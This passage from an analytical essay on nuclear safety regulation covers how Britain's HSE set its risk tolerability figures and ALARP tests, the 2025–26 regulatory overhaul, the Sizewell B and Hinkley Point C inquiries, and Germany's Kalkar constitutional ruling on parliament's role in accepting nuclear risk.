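HSE based the workers' limit on the risks workers already tolerated. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more than 1 in 1,000. HSE set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit. It argued that the public should be better protected because workers know about the risk and have some choice, but it didn't explain why the factor should be ten rather than five or fifty. It noted that the result "as it happens" matched the risk on the roads, so the traffic comparison supports the figure but is not how HSE reached it.

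Michael Barnes, the inspector at the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted the maximum risk to any member of the public to be 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. It expected most people near such a station to face a risk of about 1 in a million from normal operation and accidents together, but admitted that a few might face slightly more than the benchmark.

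These figures were stricter than the radiation limits then in force. The law allowed a worker 50 mSv a year and a member of the public 5 mSv. At the cancer rate HSE used, those doses carry risks of 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000, both intolerable on HSE's scale. Operators and government departments already worked to much lower doses. The present legal limits, 20 mSv and 1 mSv, correspond to risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000.

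### Comparing a reactor with Canvey Island

HSE had no accident record to draw on for reactor accidents that harm many people at once, so it compared them with two dangers in the Thames estuary. A survey of the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island had put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year, after safety improvements. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, required that the chance of a tide too high for the barrier be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk society would tolerate for a disaster it could hardly avoid, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which they could do without.

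HSE then looked for a reactor accident about as bad as one at Canvey. It chose one that would kill 100 to 1,000 people, immediately or eventually, because a reactor accident would also ruin land and people might dread radiation more than fire. The 1988 edition concluded that one such accident in 10,000 years across all the reactors in a modern programme would be just tolerable.

The estimates behind the comparison later changed. In 1988 HSE estimated that 20 modern reactors would be roughly ten times less likely than Canvey to cause a disaster of that size, but the estimate took little account of human error. The 1992 edition took more account of it and estimated that a programme of 20 to 50 reactors would be about as likely as Canvey to cause such a disaster.

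HSE also dropped the limit on the whole programme in 1992. It did not know how safe future designs would be, and it expected companies to propose stations one at a time, so it limited each plant instead. It acknowledged that there must be some maximum number of reactors but did not say what it was. Under the inspectors' current principles, the limit on the chance of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year at each site. Ten sites at that limit would together reach the total that HSE had called just tolerable in 1988, and a larger programme would exceed it without any site breaking its own limit.

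### One decision in numbers

Suppose an old reactor with 20 years left to run has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would eventually kill 50 people (these figures are invented). A better valve would cost £100,000 and halve that chance. Over the 20 years, it would avert an average of 0.05 deaths (20 × 1/20,000 × 50).

In 1992 HSE suggested valuing an averted death at £660,000 or more, the figure the Department of Transport used for roads. At £660,000, the valve's benefit is £33,000, a third of its cost. Whether the operator must install it depends on how far the cost can exceed the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. HSE noted that the courts had never fixed a multiplier and that neither regulators nor companies wanted one. Fingleton reports that, in practice, a plant at the upper limit must spend up to ten times the benefit, while a plant at the threshold of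 the lowest band need spend no more than the benefit. The operator would therefore have to install the valve at the upper limit, where the ceiling is £330,000, but could leave it out at the lower threshold, where the ceiling is £33,000.

The value placed on a life matters as much as the multiplier. HSE called £660,000 a minimum because research suggested that people would pay more to avoid a death that was involuntary or particularly dreaded. Tripling that figure would raise the benefit to £99,000, almost the cost of the valve. Counting evacuation and ruined land would raise the benefit further.

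Few real decisions rest on such calculations. HSE's inspectors found them of limited use because the chances of rare accidents were so uncertain and the cost of a safety feature was hard to separate from that of the rest of the design. Operators more often argue from "relevant good practice", the standards and methods that similar plants already use.

### From the document to the inspector's desk

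Nuclear inspectors judge an operator's safety case, its written demonstration that a plant is safe, against their Safety Assessment Principles. HSE first published these for reactors in 1979 and rewrote them in 1992 to incorporate the tolerability bands. HSE turned the top of the middle band into Basic Safety Limits, which a proposed plant had to meet before inspectors would consider licensing it. It also set lower figures, the Basic Safety Objectives, at which inspectors stop looking for improvements because their time would do more good elsewhere. An operator that reaches an objective is still legally required to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

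In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the bands to all industries. It kept 1 in a million as the broadly acceptable risk and added that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure also came from Canvey. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE in 2014, applies the same framework through nine numerical targets, each with a limit and an objective.

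### Who has to prove what

The NRC's objective for prompt death, 1 in 2 million a year, is 200 times lower than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, but the two aren't directly comparable. The NRC's figure is a goal for the average risk to everyone within a mile, while HSE's is a limit on the risk to the person at greatest risk. The operator's duty to reduce risk is also strictest at the British limit.

The two systems differ more in who bears the burden of proof. Once an American plant provides adequate protection, the NRC's staff must show that a backfit would improve safety substantially and be worth its cost. A British operator must show that a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit to justify omitting it. The NRC would normally have no power to order the £100,000 valve for a benefit of £33,000, while a British operator close to the limit could not justify leaving it out.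 Uncertainty about the benefit tends to favour the plant owner in the United States and the public in Britain.

This advantage is smaller than it looks because the operator knows more than the inspector about what a change would cost. HSE warned that companies' cost estimates "may well be exaggerated" and that regulators could find them expensive to check.

### Who authorised the limits

A working group of HSE officials and outside advisers wrote the tolerability document under HSE's director general, J. D. Rimington. HSE took comments until May 1988. The Health and Safety Commission, which supervised HSE, published all the comments and decided on the revision. The Commission's members represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public.

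Ministers avoided taking a position on the document. In March 1988 Viscount Davidson, answering for the government in the House of Lords, called it "a contribution to public discussion" and said the Hinkley Point inquiry would scrutinise it (Hansard, 1988). The following February Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, asked the Energy Secretary to start a study of it. The junior minister Michael Spicer replied only that people had commented on the document and that their comments had been published (Hansard, 1989).

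Parliament had enacted the duty to do what is reasonably practicable, but it never voted on 1 in 10,000 or any of the other figures. HSE did not claim that it had, and left the final judgement to Parliament and the public. The invitation to argue had some effect, since Barnes's objection led to a benchmark ten times stricter than the general limit. But Barnes could only recommend it, and HSE decided how to respond.

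### The Taskforce's complaint

In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In its report, the taskforce praised Britain's safety record but blamed regulation for much of the cost of building reactors there. It said ALARP had become a "ratchet" that required ever lower risks, even where the gain was negligible.

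Its main example is the objective for how much radiation a member of the public may receive from a nuclear site in normal operation. ONR starts from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and divides it by the risk from each millisievert (mSv), 5 in 100,000, to get 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, mostly natural radiation and medical procedures. Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. Defenders of the objective say inspectors use it only to decide when to stop, but Fingleton found that both sides treat it as a target.

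The best evidence for a ratchet is that the regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR itself says estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Good practice can tighten in the same way, when inspectors and designers treat the features of the latest plant as requirements for the next one.

The Taskforce also described the British assessment of a Japanese-American design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Its designers added expensive air filters that reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters lowered a neighbour's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. Inspectors also questioned how high a crane would lift used fuel, and one alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. They eventually accepted the original arrangement, which shows that an inspector's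 demand can fail under the existing rules, though in this case only after much delay and expense. Readers can't check these accounts because the report doesn't cite its evidence for them, partly so that people would speak openly.

The Taskforce wanted the government to define tolerable risk, since this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Ministers would direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as already ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". New legislation would replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test, whose factors would include whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Operators would no longer have to take a precaution merely because its cost did not grossly exceed its benefit.

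### The government's response

In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government accepted the Taskforce's 47 recommendations in principle, but not always in the form proposed. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law rather than abolish it. Unlike the NRC, which has proposed dropping ALARA, the government kept the duty to reduce risk even below the limits. It also kept the dose limits, the tolerability framework and the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose.

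The government calls the 0.02 mSv figure "overly conservative", but it follows arithmetically from a risk of 1 in a million and the dose assumption that ministers have kept. To change it, someone would have to argue that a risk above 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, or that the objective should not correspond to that band. The government asked an expert panel to define the bands, and the panel was due to report by June.

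The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that by late September the definitions were more than 90 days late and there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). ONR asked the public to comment on its revised Safety Assessment Principles between 27 July and 18 September, with a final version due in December (nuclear-news, 2026, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for*). People apparently had to comment on the principles before they could see the definitions meant to guide them.

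The larger changes need legislation. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave little detail (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, 2026). The government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further economic growth, climate goals and national security. In late November it still aimed to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026). The changes so far have been mostly administrative. They include revised guidance on safety cases and a group to coordinate the regulators (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

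ONR (2026) says in its annual report that its sponsorship would move on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no stake in nuclear power, to the energy department, which wants more of it built. The Taskforce had heard concerns about such a move and made no recommendation. ONR remains a separate statutory body, unlike Japan's regulator before Fukushima, but the change brings it closer to the part of government that promotes nuclear power.

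Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers have raised related objections. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) asks how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence and established principles of administrative law. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* says some risks that would now stop a licence application may come to seem acceptable. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the Chancellor in September that the regulator could speed up projects while remaining "unwavering on safety".

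Ministers have a better claim than inspectors to decide how much risk the public should bear to get electricity, and HSE always said the decision was not for regulators to make. But the government has taken nuclear expansion as its starting point and asked experts to define the bands. Parliament may have to approve a legal definition of gross disproportion, though the government's response does not require it to vote on what yearly risk of death is tolerable.

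## The Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C public inquiries

HSE wrote its tolerability document because the inspector at a planning inquiry recommended it. Such inquiries rest on the idea that people have reason to accept a risk they did not choose if informed opponents have questioned its promoters in public and someone independent has weighed the answers. John Moore, a junior energy minister in the early 1980s, expected the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor to help the government make the right decision and be "seen to have got it right".

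Hostile questioning may expose mistakes that an operator and a regulator who deal with each other every week have stopped noticing. People who lose the argument may also accept the result more readily after a fair hearing. Neither benefit is likely if the opponents can't afford to test the evidence or if the government has already decided.

### How a planning inquiry works

In the 1980s, anyone who wanted to build a large power station in England needed the Energy Secretary's consent. If the application was disputed, an inspector held a public inquiry, usually near the site. The applicant, councils and campaign groups submitted written evidence and called witnesses. Bromley Council's *London Electricity Board Depot Appeals Public Inquiry*, which is about a much smaller case, describes the usual procedure, in which lawyers for the main parties cross-examine witnesses, the inspector may also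 question them, and third parties may take part. In technical cases, expert assessors sit with the inspector as advisers.

The inspector then reports to the minister, who decides and may reject the inspector's advice. The government described the minister's role as "quasi-judicial", and ministers refused to comment on a report before deciding. According to Hansard (1987), a nuclear station also needed a licence from HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate.

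### Sizewell B

The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that supplied England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Britain's commercial reactors were mostly gas-cooled, and the new type came from the United States, where one had partly melted down at Three Mile Island. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, opened the inquiry at Snape Maltings, a nearby concert venue, on 11 January 1983. It closed on 7 March 1985, after sitting for 340 days and hearing 195 witnesses.

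The objectors had far less money than the Board. In June 1982 John Howell, the barrister for Friends of the Earth, asked for public funds so that David would at least have "a sling" against the Board's Goliath. Layfield passed the objectors' arguments to the Energy Secretary, Nigel Lawson (Hansard, 1982), who replied that the government would not pay (Hansard, *Sizewell Reactor Inquiry*).

The Board had a computer model of the whole electricity system and scenarios for the world economy over 50 years. In 2001, the economist John Kay called the gap in knowledge between the two sides "glaring". He recalled a Board witness who distinguished "open expertise" from "closed expertise", the witness's term for matters that only the Board was competent to discuss.

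Layfield tried to make up for this by investigating as well as listening. He engaged the Cambridge Energy Research Group to assess the economics independently, and the inquiry had its own barrister and held informal side-room meetings. *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, an article written during the hearings, describes the inquiry as turning into something like a commission of investigation. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue sat in on the main events and interviewed the leading parties for *Sizewell B* (1988), the fullest study of the inquiry. Their chapter *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry* is more cautious, stressing that Layfield added the new methods to an ordinary adversarial procedure.

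Layfield's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987) covers a wide range of safety evidence, including the consequences of accidents, leukaemia near Sizewell, emergency plans, sabotage and public confidence. But the inquiry heard the safety case before the inspectorate had finished assessing it. A parliamentary committee had wanted the inspectorate to license the design before the hearings began, and according to Stanley Orme, Labour's energy spokesman, the government had accepted this. In a debate on 23 February 1987, Orme complained that the inspectorate still could not grant the licence and had not received the safety report it needed (Hansard, 1987). The inspectorate was short of staff, and its chief inspector, Eddie Ryder, had told MPs the month before that it had chosen to delay new projects rather than lower its standards.

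Objectors at Snape were therefore questioning a design that the regulator had not yet approved. *Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, an article on the first year of hearings, concludes that the policy on safety review kept many details of the design out of the examination and encouraged objectors to argue about general problems that were largely insoluble. This is a serious weakness in an inquiry meant to expose technical mistakes, which are usually in the details.

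### What Layfield concluded

Layfield delivered his report in December 1986, recommending consent with conditions. It ran to about 3,000 pages and drew on testimony that Reuters' *Report justifies use of nuclear power* put at 55 tonnes. He wrote that there was no such thing as absolute safety, and that human error could have a large effect that nobody could yet reliably quantify. In his view, the minister should refuse consent unless the risk was confidently expected to be no higher than a "broadly set level of tolerability", which should reflect the public's views as far as practicable. The economic benefit also had to justify the risk.

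Meeting the first condition required knowing what the public thought. Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" but that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. He therefore recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE wrote that this attitude was new, and that people had previously tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, some of whom said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

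Peter Walker, the Energy Secretary, consented to the station on 12 March 1987, almost a year before HSE published its guidelines. He had only Layfield's judgement that the risk was tolerable, and no published standard to compare it with.

Parliament's part was small. Walker held the February debate so that MPs could speak before he decided, but told them he could only listen. The motion was a formal one to adjourn, so MPs did not vote on the plant. Orme objected that the hearings had closed a year before Chernobyl and that nobody had reopened them. David Howell, a former Conservative energy secretary, replied that the Soviet reactor was of a type the West had rejected decades earlier. His reply was reasonable about the design but didn't address Layfield's worry about human error.

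### The first Hinkley Point C

The Board next proposed Hinkley Point C, a pressurised water reactor in Somerset that was never built. The station now under construction at Hinkley Point has the same name but is a separate project, with a different owner and French-designed reactors.

Michael Barnes held the Hinkley Point C inquiry in 1988 and 1989. His staff were on secondment from the Department of Energy. When Lord Hylton asked whether this would prejudice the inquiry in the eyes of the public, the government answered that the staff were responsible only to Barnes (Hansard, 1988). The opponents included a consortium of local authorities, whose statement of case is in Cardiff University Archives' *Papers relating to the Hinkley Point Public Inquiry, 1988-89*.

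HSE gave evidence on its new tolerability figures, so objectors could challenge them at a hearing. Barnes largely accepted the document as clear and accurate but wanted stricter limits for this plant. HSE adopted his figure for the public as its benchmark for new stations. He also proposed that the average worker's risk of death should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard because an average depends on who is counted. Suppose 500 radiation workers each face a yearly risk of 1 in 2,500, which exceeds the limit. If the operator also counts 1,000 office staff who face almost no risk, the average falls to 1 in 7,500 and the plant passes without making anyone safer.

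Objectors could question HSE about how it had chosen its figures but could not get an answer on whether the electricity was worth the risk, because HSE left that judgement to Parliament and the public. In February 1989 the Labour MP Paul Flynn asked whether the Energy Secretary would submit evidence on tolerability for cross-examination. The minister replied "No" and explained that HSE had already given evidence on the subject (Hansard, 1989).

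Several departments did send witnesses, but only to explain policy. The Environment Secretary, Nicholas Ridley, confirmed that under the 1987 inquiry rules his department's witness would not be expected to discuss the merits of the government's policy on radioactive waste (Hansard, 1988). The constitutional defence of this rule is that an inspector appointed by a minister has no authority to judge ministers, who answer to Parliament, but Flynn had asked his question in Parliament.

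By the time Barnes reported, the government had lost interest in building the station. In November 1989 the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, announced that nuclear policy would wait for a review in 1994. He granted consent in September 1990 but made funding depend on that review, according to Hansard (1990).

### What the inquiries changed

Both plants received consent after their inquiries. O'Riordan and colleagues call the final political decision on Sizewell B "inevitable" and add that the general public largely ignored the hearings. If they are right, the Sizewell B inquiry did little to win acceptance from the people who would bear the risk.

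The inquiries changed how regulators worked and what they told the public. Besides HSE's document and the tighter benchmark for new stations, Layfield's recommendations led to a revision of the inspectorate's safety principles (HSE, *Safety Assessment Principles*). A ministerial answer in December lists other results (Hansard, 1987). The inspectorate wrote two of the recommendations into the site licence. The Board agreed to publish the safety report supporting the licence, except for commercial secrets, and parish councils next to the site could nominate members of a local liaison council.

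Kay argues that the Sizewell inquiry reached the wrong answer, and that the station would not have made economic sense even if electricity had sold for twice its 2001 price. The Board's model rested on unrealistic assumptions about fuel prices and construction costs, and the objectors lacked the knowledge to correct them. Layfield did find that the Board had significantly overestimated future coal and oil prices, but he still thought the station worth building. According to Kay, the truth came out in the run-up to privatisation, when ministers and company directors were reminded that they were personally liable for what they told investors.

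Kay admits that he writes with hindsight, and his subject is cost rather than safety. But cost mattered to Layfield's judgment on safety, because he thought the risk tolerable only if the station brought enough economic benefit to justify it. If it brought none, Layfield's case for tolerating the risk fails, even if every safety calculation was correct. Kay wanted inquiry teams with the power and resources to investigate for themselves. That would have helped with evidence the Board controlled, though not with predicting fuel prices. By early 1987 Layfield's consultants had published a new assessment, which found that under a broad range of assumptions nuclear power was unlikely to offer substantial savings over coal.

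The promoters complained of cost and delay. More than four years passed between the first hearing and the consent, and Orme said the government had refused to decide on any new power station in the meantime. The Department of Energy put its own costs and those it could recover from the Board at about £2.9 million by October 1985, according to Hansard (1985). O'Riordan and colleagues estimate that the inquiry cost everyone involved at least £25 million, and perhaps five times that if one accepts the Board's economic case. Even the higher figure is about 8 percent of the £1,550 million that the Board expected the station to cost. The hearings took up only about half of the four years. Layfield spent 21 months writing the bulk of the report, and the inspectorate had not issued the licence when Walker gave consent, so a shorter inquiry might not have let the Board start building much sooner.

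### The Planning Act 2008

Governments responded to the complaint about delay by narrowing what a hearing could decide. At Snape, objectors could argue that Britain did not need the station, and Layfield had to consider that argument. Under the Planning Act 2008, ministers settle the question of need beforehand in a national policy statement, which they publish for consultation and put before Parliament. In July 2011 the House of Commons voted for statements that set out an urgent need for new nuclear stations and listed eight potentially suitable sites, including Hinkley Point and Sizewell.

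Once a statement is in force, ministers must normally follow it, and inspectors may disregard objections to the merits of the policy. Under the nuclear statement, they also had to avoid duplicating the work of the safety regulators. Inspectors now take most evidence in writing and ask most of the questions at hearings themselves. They let one party question another only when testing the evidence or fairness requires it. The examination may last no more than six months.

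| Proposal | Public examination | Consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | 340 days of hearings, 1983–85 | March 1987 | Generating since 1995 |
| Hinkley Point C (first proposal) | Inquiry, 1988–89 | September 1990 | Never built |
| Hinkley Point C (present project) | Up to six months, 2012 | March 2013 | Under construction |
| Sizewell C | Up to six months, 2021 | July 2022 | Under construction |

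The democratic case for the change is strong. Whether Britain needs nuclear power is a national question, and elected MPs have a better claim to answer it than a barrister running a local inquiry. Answering it once also avoids repeating the argument at every site. But the Commons could only approve or reject a text that the energy department had written, and MPs voting on a policy do not cross-examine the officials who made the forecasts behind it. Losing cross-examination may matter less than objectors think, because at Snape it had failed to expose the true cost of Sizewell B, though the Act did not replace it with the investigation that Kay wanted.

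Walberswick Parish Council's *Planning Inspectorate completes its work on Sizewell C* reports about a week of open hearings on Sizewell C and another 15 hearings on particular issues. The inspectors received 4,204 documents, compared with 1,182 for the current Hinkley Point C project. One issue was the lack of an assured supply of drinking water for either construction or 60 years of operation. The inspectors would not recommend consent until this was resolved. The minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, consented anyway, and the courts upheld his decision. The nuclear policy statement did not strictly bind him, because it covered only stations due to operate by the end of 2025, but he still gave it weight.

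Parliament came closer to voting on the risk itself in late 2010. European law required governments to show that any new practice involving radiation would do more good than harm. The Energy Secretary, Chris Huhne, decided that the EPR, the French design chosen for Hinkley Point and Sizewell, passed this test. Both Houses approved the regulations that put his decision into law, but they did not vote on any limit for how often a core could be damaged or for the yearly risk of death to people living nearby.

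## Germany's Kalkar ruling and the part of parliament

On a stricter view of democracy than the British one, only an elected parliament, acting by statute, may decide that citizens must live with a chance of catastrophe. A bill goes through public debate, the opposition can attack it, and voters can find out who supported it, whereas a regulator can issue guidelines without any of this.

German constitutional law comes closer to this view than British or American law does. On 8 August 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down statutes, ruled in a case about a reactor at Kalkar. It had to decide whether the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, had itself decided enough before officials licensed the plant.

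### The essentiality doctrine

In the nineteenth century, German governments needed a statute mainly when they interfered with someone's liberty or property. The Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, made basic rights binding on every branch of the state. In the 1970s the Constitutional Court drew from it the essentiality doctrine, which requires parliament itself to make the decisions that matter most for basic rights. In December 1977, for example, the Court held that education ministries could not introduce sex education in schools without a statute.

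Parliament must settle the essential questions in the law itself. A statute that left nuclear regulation entirely to a minister's discretion would not meet this requirement. Congress's undefined standard of "adequate protection" would have raised the same problem in Germany.

### A farmer's lawsuit

The SNR 300 plant at Kalkar was a fast breeder, like the reactor near Detroit. It was designed to run on plutonium and be cooled by liquid sodium. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required a licence for any reactor. Authorities could grant one only if the applicant took every precaution against damage that was necessary in the light of "the state of science and technology".

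The authorities issued the first partial construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. He lost in the local administrative court and appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster. In August 1977 the Münster judges suspended the case and asked the Constitutional Court whether section 7 was valid. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) lists their grounds as the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The judges feared that an economy running on plutonium would endanger citizens' freedom as well as their safety, and they doubted that parliament had chosen such an economy when it legislated in 1959. The federal government replied that the Münster court had applied the essentiality principle too broadly and misjudged the consequences of breeder reactors.

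### What the Court decided

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that only the legislature may decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the choice so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. The judges rejected the broader idea that every important decision belongs to parliament, since the Basic Law gives some far-reaching choices to the chancellor or the president, who have democratic legitimacy of their own.

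The judges then held that the legislature had decided the question in the Atomic Energy Act, and that the Act covered breeders. In their view, Parliament did not have to add a clause accepting the risks, because it "bears the political responsibility for the consequences of its decision". This is the weakest part of the reasoning. Like Congress in 1954, the Bundestag had accepted a risk of unknown size, and the risk it accepted came from a type of plant that Germany did not yet have.

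The judges next considered the objection that the Act was too vague. They compared three phrases a legislature can use. If the law refers to "generally recognised technical rules", an official only has to find out what most practitioners do, but practice lags behind research. The "state of the art" is more demanding, because a method can count before most of the profession has adopted it. The "state of science and technology" is the strictest, because the applicant must take the precautions that the latest research shows to be necessary. If engineers can't yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence. The judges called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They thought fixed safety rules, even if parliament could write them, would soon be out of date and leave people less safe.

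The Court also held that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine a law if new developments undermine its basis. That duty had not yet arisen at Kalkar, because the plant was a prototype and parliament would not decide on commercial breeders before the 1990s. No one could yet know whether the technology would prove useful or harmful, and judges had no legal test for replacing the politicians' guess with their own.

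Finally, the court considered the risk that remains after every required precaution. Section 7 permits no actual damage, but it allows a licence even when no one can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of damage must be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it must be. The judges reasoned that demanding absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every use of technology, so assessments based on "practical reason" had to be enough. German lawyers call the uncertainty beyond that threshold residual risk. The judges considered it inescapable, and held that all citizens had to bear it as a burden of living in society.

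### Whether practical reason hides a number

In reactor safety, "practical reason" means more than the common sense of an ordinary citizen. Officials applying ordinary German police law judge danger largely by everyday experience, but Marburger (1981) points out that this rarely works in technical safety law, where estimates of probability have to rest on expert judgement. Few people have any experience of an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

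The experts also determined in practice where residual risk began. In 1982 a Bundestag commission noted that designers of pressurised water reactors, the most common type, did not have to allow for accidents in which the core melts, because leaving them out was the state of the art worldwide. Yet the German Risk Study of 1979 had estimated the frequency of a core melt at the Biblis B plant at about 1 in 10,000 per year. If 20 such reactors ran for 30 years, the chance of at least one core melt would be about 6 percent. The study expected most melts to do far less harm than the worst case, so the risk of a disaster was much smaller. Still, the limits of human knowledge can justify making citizens bear dangers that nobody has thought of, but they are a poor justification for core melts, which experts had recognised and judged too rare to design against.

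The Court set no numerical limit on risk. This can be defended because an authority that must require the best possible protection cannot stop at a fixed accident frequency and has to respond when research changes. Parliament can also change what risk is acceptable. In 1994 it required any new reactor to be designed so that even a practically excluded accident, such as a core melt, would not call for drastic measures outside the plant. The Bundestag thus made a political choice about how severe the residual risk could be, without naming a probability. It left existing plants under the old rule.

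The Court later limited the argument from flexibility. In its climate order of March 2021, it held that parliament itself must set the total emissions allowed in given periods, and that merely approving government ordinances was no substitute. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) said this requirement was compatible with dynamic protection of rights, because the task was to create a framework for future development rather than to keep up with new knowledge. Officials can measure emissions but can only calculate accident frequencies, though scientists cannot discover the right level of either. The climate order makes it harder to argue that a figure on which lives depend is too technical for a parliament to set.

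### Procedure as a protection

In December 1979 the Court decided another nuclear power case, about the Mülheim-Kärlich plant near Koblenz. The builders had moved the reactor building about 70 metres because of the ground beneath it, and officials let work on the new layout proceed without reopening the public procedure. A woman living nearby complained that this violated her right to life and physical integrity.

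She lost, but the Court accepted much of her argument. It held that a state that licenses a nuclear plant shares responsibility for the danger. Rules that let neighbours see and object to the plans are therefore part of how the state protects their lives, and an authority that ignores those rules may violate a basic right. Two judges, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, dissented because they thought this had happened at Mülheim-Kärlich. The ruling gave people who had no vote on how much risk was acceptable a right to be heard on the plant that would expose them to it.

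### The Bundestag looks again

On 14 December 1978, four months after the Court's order, the Bundestag let construction at Kalkar continue but required a second parliamentary decision before the plant could operate. It set up an inquiry commission of MPs and outside experts to prepare that decision. In 1980 the commission recommended a study comparing the breeder's risks with those of a modern pressurised water reactor, a type parliament already tolerated.

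One study, by the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), an institute that advised the government, found a severe core accident at Kalkar less likely than a core melt in a water reactor. Another, by a team of nuclear critics under the physicist Jochen Benecke, put the danger orders of magnitude higher. The Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the interim report of a second commission, gives GRS's estimate that the chance of an explosion stronger than the plant was designed for was 1 in 100 million a year. Commission members who rejected the critics' study cited its claim that an accident would very probably kill 2.7 million people and permanently contaminate an area twice the size of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state in which Kalkar lies.

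The majority dismissed the critics' figures as scientifically untenable and concluded that the breeder was about as safe as a water reactor. Although MPs had taken the decision back from the experts, they still had to choose between experts. Several members of the majority wrote that checking data and methods was not enough and that they also had to judge which studies to trust.

The minority, which included the Bundestag commission's chairman, Harald Schäfer, wanted to refuse permission. Neither study covered sabotage, war or unplanned actions by staff, so the minority regarded the probability of an accident as essentially unknown. It also argued that the worst accident at Kalkar would be much worse than at a water reactor. It held that a risk is acceptable only in return for a benefit, and thought the plant no longer offered one. The majority considered only safety, because its instructions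 did not cover cost or future breeders. It therefore left out the part of the decision that parliament was better placed than engineers to make. In December 1982, after a change of government, the Bundestag lifted its reservation.

### Wyhl and the authority of the executive

Meanwhile, the administrative courts disagreed about how much of a safety decision they could review. In 1977 the court in Freiburg had blocked a reactor at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, because the plans lacked a concrete shield against a bursting pressure vessel. The higher court in Mannheim reversed the decision on 30 March 1982. The Bundestag commission reports that the Mannheim judges relied on the German Risk Study and compared the risk of death from a reactor accident with the risk of being killed by lightning, about 0.6 per million people a year. The judges added that parliament had known of the study and had not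 moved to close the plants.

The judges found the risk tolerable based on an expert estimate, a comparison with an everyday danger and parliament's silence. That silence means somewhat more in Germany than it would in the United States, because the Constitutional Court had told parliament that it might have to reconsider. Opponents also put the question formally in two Bundestag bills, neither of which became law. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die sofortige Stillegung von Atomanlagen* would have closed every plant at once, and a later bill would have closed them by the end of 1996.

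The Federal Administrative Court upheld the Wyhl permit on 19 December 1985. It held that the Atomic Energy Act makes the executive responsible for investigating and assessing risk, and that judges may not replace this assessment with their own. The authority must consider every scientifically tenable view, including minority views, and allow for uncertainty with cautious assumptions. A court may check whether it did so. A court was still citing the Wyhl judgment to claimants in 2008, according to a brief that IPPNW, a physicians' organisation opposed to nuclear weapons and nuclear power, published for people who wanted the Biblis plant closed.

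The argument for this restraint is that judges know no more about reactor engineering than members of parliament do. Papier (1981), who later became president of the Constitutional Court, had already called judicial control of large projects substantially dysfunctional, partly because a long administrative procedure was followed by up to three levels of court. But parliament had left the threshold of acceptable risk to the executive, and after Wyhl the courts would not set it either. Judges could still check whether the authority had assessed the risks carefully. In 1998 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment of a permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant because the authority had not properly assessed the earthquake risk. The plant, which had run commercially for about a year, never restarted.

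### The end of the Kalkar reactor

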